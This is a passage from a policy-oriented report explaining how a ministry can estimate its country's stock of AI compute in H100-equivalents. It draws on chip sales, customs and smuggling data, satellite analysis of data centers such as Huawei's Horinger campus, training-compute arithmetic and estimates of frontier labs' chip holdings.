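A ministry can't learn much about its own country from a world total, so the next step in the published data is to divide the chips among their owners, again starting from what Nvidia tells investors. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft. For 2025 it raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13 percent, because Meta's total capital spending had grown so fast that a constant share looked implausible.

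Large customers also get a discount of perhaps 5 to 10 percent, so they get more chips per dollar than average. If discounted buyers make up half the market, their chip counts should be 3 to 6 percent higher than an estimate based on their share of revenue. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simpler to assign because those companies own them.

Using this method, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

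Governments elsewhere would like to know who owns the rest, but the data are limited. Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot separate, many of them smaller cloud companies. Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI" brought in 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025, with customers mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. But this marketing term has no clear definition, and Nvidia gives no figure for any single country.

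Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns AI chips but not where the chips are or how they are used, and ownership alone isn't enough to infer either. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very few of the chips they run on, so their computing power is listed under the cloud companies they rent from.

The five companies' 71 percent is a share by owner, while the 72 percent for the United States, which is based on customs data, is a share by location. The two figures are close only by coincidence. The ownership figure includes a Microsoft chip in Ireland but excludes a chip in Texas that belongs to CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud company. Only the Texas chip counts toward the location figure.

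The gap between ownership and location can be large in other parts of the AI industry too. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared where companies are headquartered with where production and operations take place. They linked Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. They linked Vietnamese companies to one position and found four on Vietnamese territory.

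### Imports, re-exports and diverted chips

A government that wants to count by location can start from customs records, which is how Epoch AI produces its national shares. Published trade statistics are a poor substitute for these detailed records. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes about 10 percent, so it must import about 15 percent of world production. But it reports chip imports of only $40 billion, about 3 percent of the world's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). This is probably partly because many chips enter the country inside finished products, which customs officers record as computers, phones or cars.

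AI chips are hard to count in trade statistics because many arrive inside servers. The standard customs codes also group AI chips with ordinary processors and AI servers with office computers, according to the trade data site World Trade Atlas. A ministry can make a better estimate than outsiders if its customs service lets it read individual declarations, with product names and invoices. It could then search for Nvidia servers by model and divide their total value by a price per chip, much as Epoch AI does with revenue.

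The ministry also has to subtract chips that leave the country. Trading hubs re-export many of the chips they import, and some of those chips never appear in the hub's export records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that smuggling would explain the pattern. If so, an estimate based on Malaysia's records would include billions of dollars' worth of servers that are no longer there.

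A single company can greatly affect these estimates. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to figures cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Journalists reported that these imports included at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this in court.

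Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two approaches:

- The first adds up the publicly alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. The detection rate is mostly guesswork, with a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent.
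- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, based on interviews by journalists.

The two approaches give reassuringly close medians of 530,000 and 700,000. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000. It is not fully independent of Epoch AI's estimate, because ChinaTalk's figure and the gray-market half of Epoch AI's both build on the same CNAS estimate of smuggling in 2024.

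Smuggling moves chips from one country's stock to another's but leaves the world total unchanged, because Nvidia had already recorded the sales. Legally reselling used servers abroad has the same effect, while reselling them within a country does not change its stock. US policymakers are increasingly interested in technical ways to verify where a chip is (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*), and these could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

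### Chips that aren't running

A chip may be in the country but not yet in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The server then has to reach the data center, where the operator has to install it and connect it to power. Epoch AI says this can take weeks or months after delivery.

CoreWeave is one of the few companies for which outsiders can estimate the difference. In early 2025 it reported a lag of about three months between buying chips and earning money from them. Epoch AI assumed that the lag had fallen to about five weeks by the end of the year, because leaving chips idle had become so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave then owned 852,000 H100e and had 781,000 in operation, so about 8 percent were waiting for power.

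Political delays can leave far more chips idle. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, November 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Together they had more computing power than xAI's two Colossus data centers had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's sales would normally include these chips, and Hong Kong's import records might too, but the chips add no working capacity until someone installs them.

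Chips also wear out or become too expensive to run. Epoch AI suggests a typical lifespan of 3 to 6 years but doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. This makes little difference to the world total because sales have grown so fast. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from compute in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. If all of it had come from the A100, the main chip before the H100, at about $12,000 each, Nvidia would have sold roughly 940,000 chips. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's rated speed, so these chips would equal about 0.3 million H100e. Scrapping them all would reduce a world total of 20 million H100e by about 1.5 percent.

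A single country can be in a very different position. For example, a country that equipped its universities with A100s in 2022 and has bought few chips since could lose most of its stock to retirements within a few years.

### The stock equation

A ministry can combine these corrections in one equation for each year, with every term in H100e:

Stock at year's end = stock at the start + domestic production + imports − exports and re-exports − chips diverted abroad − chips retired

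Imports should include any chips smuggled in. Subtracting the chips that have arrived but have no power yet gives the working stock.

Suppose a country makes no AI chips of its own and starts the year with 100,000 H100e, all running. It retires 10 percent of them during the year.

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Stock on January 1 | 100,000 |
| Imports | +80,000 |
| Recorded re-exports | −10,000 |
| Diverted abroad without a record | −5,000 |
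| Retired | −10,000 |
| **Stock on December 31** | **155,000** |
| Delivered but not yet powered | −20,000 |
| **Working stock on December 31** | **135,000** |

If the ministry had simply added the imports to the opening stock, it would have reported 180,000 H100e, a third more than the country could use.

The corrections also have errors. If the ministry converts customs values into chips using a price 15 percent too high, it undercounts imports by about 10,000 H100e, as much as the whole allowance for retired chips. Diverted chips are the hardest to estimate because nobody recorded them leaving.

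Mistakes in the opening stock last longest, because each year's total starts from the one before. If 10 percent of the stock is retired each year, an overcount of 20,000 H100e in the first year shrinks to 18,000 a year later and about 12,000 after five years. The ministry could limit these mistakes by inspecting the country's largest data centers once and using that count as its starting point.

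## Estimating the stock from buildings and power

Inspecting a data center from the inside requires permission, but outsiders can roughly estimate its computing capacity from satellite images. A large AI data center gives off so much heat that most designs need cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers can draw, which in turn indicates how many chips there are. Epoch AI has applied this method to 96 sites, mostly in the United States. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, and with cooling and other overheads they could draw far more electricity than New York City does at its peak.

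### How analysts find a site

The search for data centers usually starts with news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, analysts looked through satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana. Analysts find other sites by chance. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

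From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except for its electrical substation and its rows of cooling fans and backup generators. None of these signs is fully reliable. In China and the Gulf the substation is often inside a building, and elsewhere a nearby substation may serve a different customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even a very large data center may look too ordinary to identify if nobody knows roughly where it is. Small ones inside existing office or industrial buildings are even harder to identify.

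Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-meter pixels, are good enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. To count fans, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. A ministry could easily afford a few images a year of each large site in its country.

### Permits, substations and company statements

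In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The application lists the number and capacity of the planned generators. Forty generators of 3 MW each would suggest a site of about 120 MW, since owners often buy enough backup to cover peak demand. But some sites, especially the largest new ones, have much less backup, so generator capacity alone isn't enough to estimate a site's power demand. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

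Permits describe plans, and companies don't always keep to them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, after construction had begun. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

Substations give another estimate of power. The Memphis utility published a map of two substations at Colossus, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. A third is about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the Federation of American Scientists estimated its capacity at roughly 150 MW too. That matches the additional 150 MW xAI had requested from the utility.

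Company statements need the most checking. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that its 100 MW site in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows a building with unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. A statistician relying on the first announcement would have added 100 MW to the country's stock for 2025, when the site had no working computers.

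### From cooling units to H100e

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

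Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling units remove from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at maximum power, not the average over a year. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. The server overhead covers processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. The last step, from chips to H100e, is the same as in the sales model.

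For Nvidia's GB200 system, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. Each AI chip in it counts as about 2.53 H100e and has a rated power of about 1,200 watts, so it needs about 2,090 watts of IT power. A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold:

100,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 48,000 chips

48,000 × 2.53 ≈ 121,000 H100e

Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two AI chips, but people in the industry who speak of "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 chips. An analyst who takes the figure to mean modules will count 100,000 chips, twice the intended number.

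A ministry that can see electricity bills could estimate a site's capacity without examining the cooling fans, but it would need a different correction, because large AI data centers on average use only 60 to 80 percent of the power they can draw. A site that averages 84 MW could have a capacity of 105 to 140 MW.

### The chip inside the building

Satellite images don't show which chips a building contains. If the owner hasn't disclosed this, Epoch AI assumes that it installed the chips it was buying about one quarter before the building opened. The type of chip greatly affects the estimate, because chips differ in how much computation they do per watt. The table applies several ratios to the same 100 MW of IT power. The GB200 and H100 rows start from the power of one chip, and the others from Epoch AI's figures for whole sites.

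| Chips in the building | Basis | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Stargate Abilene: 1,019,000 H100e, 824 MW | 124,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W per chip | 121,000 |
| Amazon Trainium | New Carlisle, Indiana: 818,000 H100e, 1,037 MW | 79,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | About 1,420 W per chip | 70,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | Horinger, China: 81,000 H100e, 170 MW | 48,000 |

The GB200 estimate for the 100 MW building is 70 percent too high if the building contains H100s, and two and a half times too high if it contains Huawei's chips. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has more electrical power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing power. The risk of error is smallest for companies that buy mainly one kind of chip, such as Google, and greatest for colocation buildings, where the tenant may be unknown.

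### How accurate the power estimates are

A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides the cleanest test of the cooling model. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. Standard industry conversions turn that into about 212 MW, within 1 percent of the prediction. This confirms the cooling capacity, but the computers' power still has to be inferred from it. With a peak PUE of 1.2, IT power could be from about 175 to 210 MW.

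Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were nearly exact in both. Where Epoch AI had another reference, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of it. The errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly to fit these references, so it will probably be less accurate for other sites. In principle it could be much less accurate, because the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice the predicted heat, depending on how the operator runs it.

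Overall, Epoch AI finds that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW therefore implies a true value of roughly 70 to 140 MW, with one site in five falling outside that range. At the GB200 ratio, the range is equivalent to 86,000 to 169,000 H100e, not counting uncertainty about the chip type.

Adding up many sites reduces some of this error. If the errors at ten equally large sites were independent, the total would be within about 11 percent of the truth four times out of five. They are not fully independent, because the analysts use the same assumptions about cooling and overheads everywhere, and a wrong assumption shifts the estimate for every site in the same direction.

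The best protection against error is to combine several kinds of evidence about a site. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. Epoch AI judged 147 MW, near the low end, the most trustworthy. If the highest estimate were correct, each building would have 29 percent more power than the database lists. That is a fairly good result, but OpenAI and its partners have publicized this site heavily, and most sites have fewer sources.

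The worst published mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The analysts noticed the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size. A similar mistake that overestimated a site's power by 50 percent might have gone unnoticed.

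The model does not work at all for some buildings. Amazon's standard design shows no obvious fans from above, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal so little about chips and electricity consumption. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees in part, regarding the images as a good way to verify construction and a rough way to estimate capacity. It notes that Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus gave 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Because the range is so wide, this match is only weak evidence that the method is accurate. The Federation's assessment is also not an independent test of Epoch AI's database, since it was written by someone who had worked on that database.

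### Scaling up from the sites that analysts know

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database started with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) put the share at about 27 percent in July 2026, with more than 60 sites, three of them in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites in September. The increase in the database's total between July and September came largely from better searching.

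It's tempting to divide a country's known capacity by the coverage rate to estimate what it really has. For a country with 500,000 H100e in the database, that gives:

500,000 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 1.1 million H100e

The ends of the interval give estimates of about 630,000 (at 79 percent coverage) and 1.7 million (at 30 percent). The higher estimate is more than two and a half times the lower, and that range is too wide for most decisions about subsidies or the grid.

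The uncertainty is wider than this because 46 percent is a world average, and the database's coverage of any one country could be very different. Epoch AI began the database with the United States and favors large sites, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to balance its coverage. In Malaysia, the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor has 473 MW of IT power. Dividing that by 46 percent would add 555 MW of data centers that may not exist. If a country's compute is spread across a hundred small buildings, the database might include none of them, and the estimate would be zero.

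National shares are less sensitive to low coverage. If the database missed the same fraction of every country's compute, the shares would still be correct. They are wrong when coverage differs between countries. For example, if the database listed 8 million H100e in the United States and 2 million elsewhere, the American share would appear to be 80 percent. But if those figures covered half of the compute in the United States and only 35 percent of the rest, the true share would be 74 percent.

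A ministry should treat the database's total for its own country as a minimum and look for the missing sites itself. It can ask grid companies, which know every customer that draws more than a few megawatts.

### Horinger, a site without public permits

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The analysts had to rely mainly on satellite images, company disclosures and what they knew about Huawei's chips. For Stargate Abilene, they had regulatory filings and drone images, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

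The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the north zone because its roofs have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so the north zone's buildings are probably used for ordinary computing. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment. Their combined IT power, estimated with the cooling model, is 286 MW.

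Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then uses satellite images to date the opening of each building. In some images, the fans on the cooling towers have colored "ghosts" because the camera records each color at a slightly different moment, while the blades are moving. One image also shows what looks like water vapor above a tower. The report combines these signs with parked cars and the absence of cranes to conclude that the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026.

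The fourth building showed no signs of operating. Epoch AI used a local government announcement as a partial substitute for a permit. According to the announcement, the building had completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers and estimated that the building would open in late December.

Cooling equipment shows how much a building could hold, but operators don't always fill it. A report on the wider Horinger district put the share of occupied server racks at about 76 percent, and Epoch AI applied this figure to Huawei's buildings. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW is for the three that are running.

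Cottier and Bye converted power into a chip count using Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, with a lag of four months. They concluded that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to roughly 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Using the full 286 MW and assuming Nvidia's latest chips would have given about 346,000 H100e, more than four times as much.

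The chips at Horinger would be 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which seems reasonable for one of the country's largest sites. But this is a weak check, because the Horinger count and the total sold both depend on the same disputed sales estimates.

Even without permits, the analysts could establish where the site is, when each building opened and roughly how much power it has. The upper end of the interval for the number of chips is almost four times the lower end. The owner was easy to identify because Huawei runs the site and makes the chips. Ownership is less clear at VNET Bayin Ulanqab, another large campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 108,000 H100e and describes the owner of the chips only as "possibly" ByteDance.

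The study's headline comparison was also soon out of date. Cottier and Bye found that Horinger had 7 percent as much computing power as Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center. On November 27, two weeks after their article, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1,475,000 H100e, up from about 1.1 million. Horinger had not changed, but it now had only 5.5 percent as much computing power as Colossus 2.

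### Buildings compared with chip sales

Chip sales give a much better estimate of the world's total AI compute than buildings do. Epoch AI's sales model came within about 7 percent of Nvidia's own count of its recent chips, while the building method has so far accounted for about half of that total. The sales model also starts with known types of chip, which researchers using the building method usually have to guess.

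Estimating the stock from buildings assigns chips to the country where they are installed. A site in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia's total, whoever owns the chips and whichever hub they passed through. The method also comes closer to measuring the chips in use, because it leaves out those in storage. Sales figures include the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, but a satellite analyst would not count them in any data center. However, the building method will miss smuggled chips if their new owners spread them over many small sites.

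The methods share data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI uses sales data to infer which chips are in a building, and it calculates the 46 percent coverage by dividing the compute it has found by the total from the sales model. Scaling the compute at known sites up to 100 percent coverage worldwide would therefore return the sales model's total.

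A ministry can check its country's stock by comparing two independent estimates, one from customs records and one from its own list of buildings. The imaginary country in the previous section ended its year with a working stock of 135,000 H100e. If its known data centers had room for only 110,000, the ministry would have to explain the other 25,000. They might be in small sites the ministry overlooked, or have left the country without a record.

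### Why published national shares differ

In 2025, many reports stated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power. The figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and the dataset behind it, which Epoch AI calls GPU clusters. This dataset is older than the one on data centers and relies mostly on public reports instead of satellite images. The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering six years in 12-day steps. A language model extracted the names of possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, and people checked the results.

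In the dataset, the United States had about 75 percent of total performance in March 2025 and China had 15 percent, which together make up the 90 percent that CNAS uses. But the dataset held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and its coverage was very uneven, with 43 percent of Meta's chips, less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. The researchers still considered the distribution between countries broadly representative. They could check this only for China, where a market research firm's national total implied that the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the country's compute, about the same as for the world.

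Individual systems strongly affect estimates from a sample this small. The first Colossus provided over a fifth of the American total, though removing it would still leave the US with about 70 percent, down from 75. The smaller shares are less robust. China's rose to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then fell again, and the researchers could not tell whether the change was real or they had missed American systems.

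The customs-based shares (72 percent for the United States, about 10 for China and 18 for everyone else) count chips delivered since 2022, while the GPU clusters dataset counts systems running in March 2025, including some older ones. The number format explains much of the difference in China's share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated its shares in 16-bit operations, which put the United States ahead of China by about 5 to 1. In H100e, the same systems total 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. The American lead over China grows to about 8 to 1, and China's share falls to 11 percent at most, close to the customs figure, probably because many chips in China had no fast 8-bit mode.

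Incomplete coverage probably explains why countries outside the United States and China have 10 percent of the total in one estimate and 18 percent in the other. The choice of format can't explain the difference. The lower estimate included only systems with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading machine, which by March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100e. A country with its chips spread over many university clusters would barely be counted. The researchers also say they were likely to miss systems described only in languages other than English and Chinese. Customs records have gaps too, particularly in trading hubs, but they don't depend on publicity or the size of the machine. The 18 percent figure is therefore probably closer to the truth.

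## How much of the stock can be used to train large models

National totals in H100e count AI chips regardless of where they are or what they are used for. A country with 100,000 H100e could train a large model if the chips were on one campus built for training, but not if they were spread across a thousand server rooms used to answer customers' questions.

### Operations available to one training run

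The total work that a group of chips can put into one model is:

Training operations = number of chips × rated speed × utilization × duration in seconds

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful calculation. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100e that trains one model for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. The H100's rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit numbers, but developers still do much of their training with 16-bit numbers, at half that speed. With a utilization of 33 percent, the cluster delivers:

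100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations

For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 GPUs for 95 days at 33 percent utilization, according to *Compute in America*, a series by IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank). Each A100 is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the formula gives about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a twelfth of what the imaginary cluster could do.

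The result falls quickly if utilization is poor or if the run gets only part of the cluster:

| Utilization | Whole cluster | Half of it | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 33% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |

The largest figure is forty times the smallest, although the installed stock is the same in both cases.

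A developer can partly make up for a small cluster by training for longer. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but OpenAI trained it on a cluster only 6 times as fast. The rest came from training for 95 days instead of 15 and raising utilization from 20 to 33 percent. However, IFP estimates that a developer whose run would last more than about 14 months does better to start later with improved chips and software.

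### Chip type, memory, links and number format

Some AI chips are poor candidates for training because they were designed for other work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, describes a chip that the company designed to run finished models. If a ministry converted such chips to H100e using their rated speed, its total would include capacity that nobody intends to use for training.

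Training also needs more memory than inference. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets) takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form. A common training method also stores corrections and running averages for every parameter, for a total of about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the model for inference, but training would take at least 200. With H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, training would take at least 114, yet each H200 still counts as one H100e.

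The H100e is also a poor measure of serving capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

Slow links between chips lower utilization. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same rated speed but moves data more slowly. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assumed a lower utilization than usual, 15 to 35 percent, when they estimated what two Chinese companies had spent on training. A thousand H800s will probably get less training done than a thousand H100s, even though the two groups are equal in H100e.

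The number format can change the estimate by a factor of two. If the imaginary cluster trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, it would deliver 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Some developers already train in 8-bit, but MiniMax-M2 is the only model in Denain and Wu's sample that was trained that way. Chips with no fast 8-bit mode, which are common in China, are no slower in 16-bit than in 8-bit, so a count in H100e understates what they can contribute to a 16-bit run.

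### How large a cluster has to be

Turning the formula around gives the size of cluster that a run of a given size needs. These figures assume 90 days, 16-bit numbers and a utilization of 33 percent:

| Training operations | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 8,300 |
| 4.2 × 10²⁵ (twice GPT-4) | 17,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 390,000 |

The second row closely matches a real case. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, with around twice as much computation as GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s in 2024.

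The size of a cluster is only an upper limit on the size of a training run. By the end of 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but its largest disclosed run after that, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

Any threshold for a "large" cluster also goes out of date. A cluster of 10,000 H100e is still enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in three months, which would be a considerable achievement for researchers in most countries. But Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100e, could in principle deliver 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time, almost 150 times as many as the smaller cluster.

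### What the leading developers use

Most AI companies don't disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the number. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the power capacity of the data centers it rents, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this as IT power and assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a short delay for installation. It then converts the power into H100e, as it does for a single building, and gets 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

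A second model starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

This model gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two models use largely different data, so their agreement is good evidence for the estimate. It may still be partly luck, because they agreed less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending model gave 506,000 and the power model 384,000. The main risk for the power model is that OpenAI's figure might include cooling and other overheads, which would lower the 2025 total to just over 1 million.

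Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

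The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are much less reliable than OpenAI's. Both labs share chips with parent companies that also run advertising and recommendation systems, and Google rents out computing power as well. Epoch AI's guess that DeepMind gets between a third and two thirds of Google's AI compute is based on a few remarks by executives and outside analysts. The Anthropic estimate depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, but the estimate is consistent with the 470,000 H100e that Epoch AI counted at the Amazon campus in Indiana, which is only one of Anthropic's sites.

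Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51 percent. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half. Smaller AI companies, open models, recommendation systems, image generators and scientific models probably use much of the rest.

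In these estimates, "use" means that the developer has the chips available. Epoch AI does not model how busy the chips are, and companies disclose little about it. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company's stock market filing does not state how much of that capacity has arrived or is in use.

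### Research, training and serving

Developers also need chips for inference, which means running models for their customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and, by Epoch AI's figures, $1.8 billion on inference, so nearly three quarters of the combined spending went to R&D. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's explorer. Another Epoch AI analysis puts inference at about 40 percent.

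Leaked accounts support the lower figure for inference. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft and that its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If the first amount was all for computing and the second all for inference, inference took 41 percent of the combined spending. Both assumptions are rough. Epoch AI uses press reports that put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference about 40 percent of the total.

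Developers use most of their R&D computing for work other than the final training runs that produce released models, such as experiments, generating artificial training data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations performed, because developers keep chips busier during a final run than during experiments.

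These figures suggest that only a small share of the world's stock trains released models at any time. If all five leading developers split their compute evenly between R&D and serving, about 3 million H100e went to R&D at the end of 2025, or a fifth of the working stock. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of that, they used only about 2 to 4 percent of the world's working AI compute. It is not known whether DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI divide their chips this way, so the true share could easily be twice or half as high.

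### Whether scattered chips should count

One way to measure a country's training compute is to count only large clusters with fast links, on the grounds that small, separate clusters can't complete a large run in reasonable time, however many there are. The opposing view is that the whole stock matters, because operators can switch chips between serving and training, and developers can spread training over several sites.

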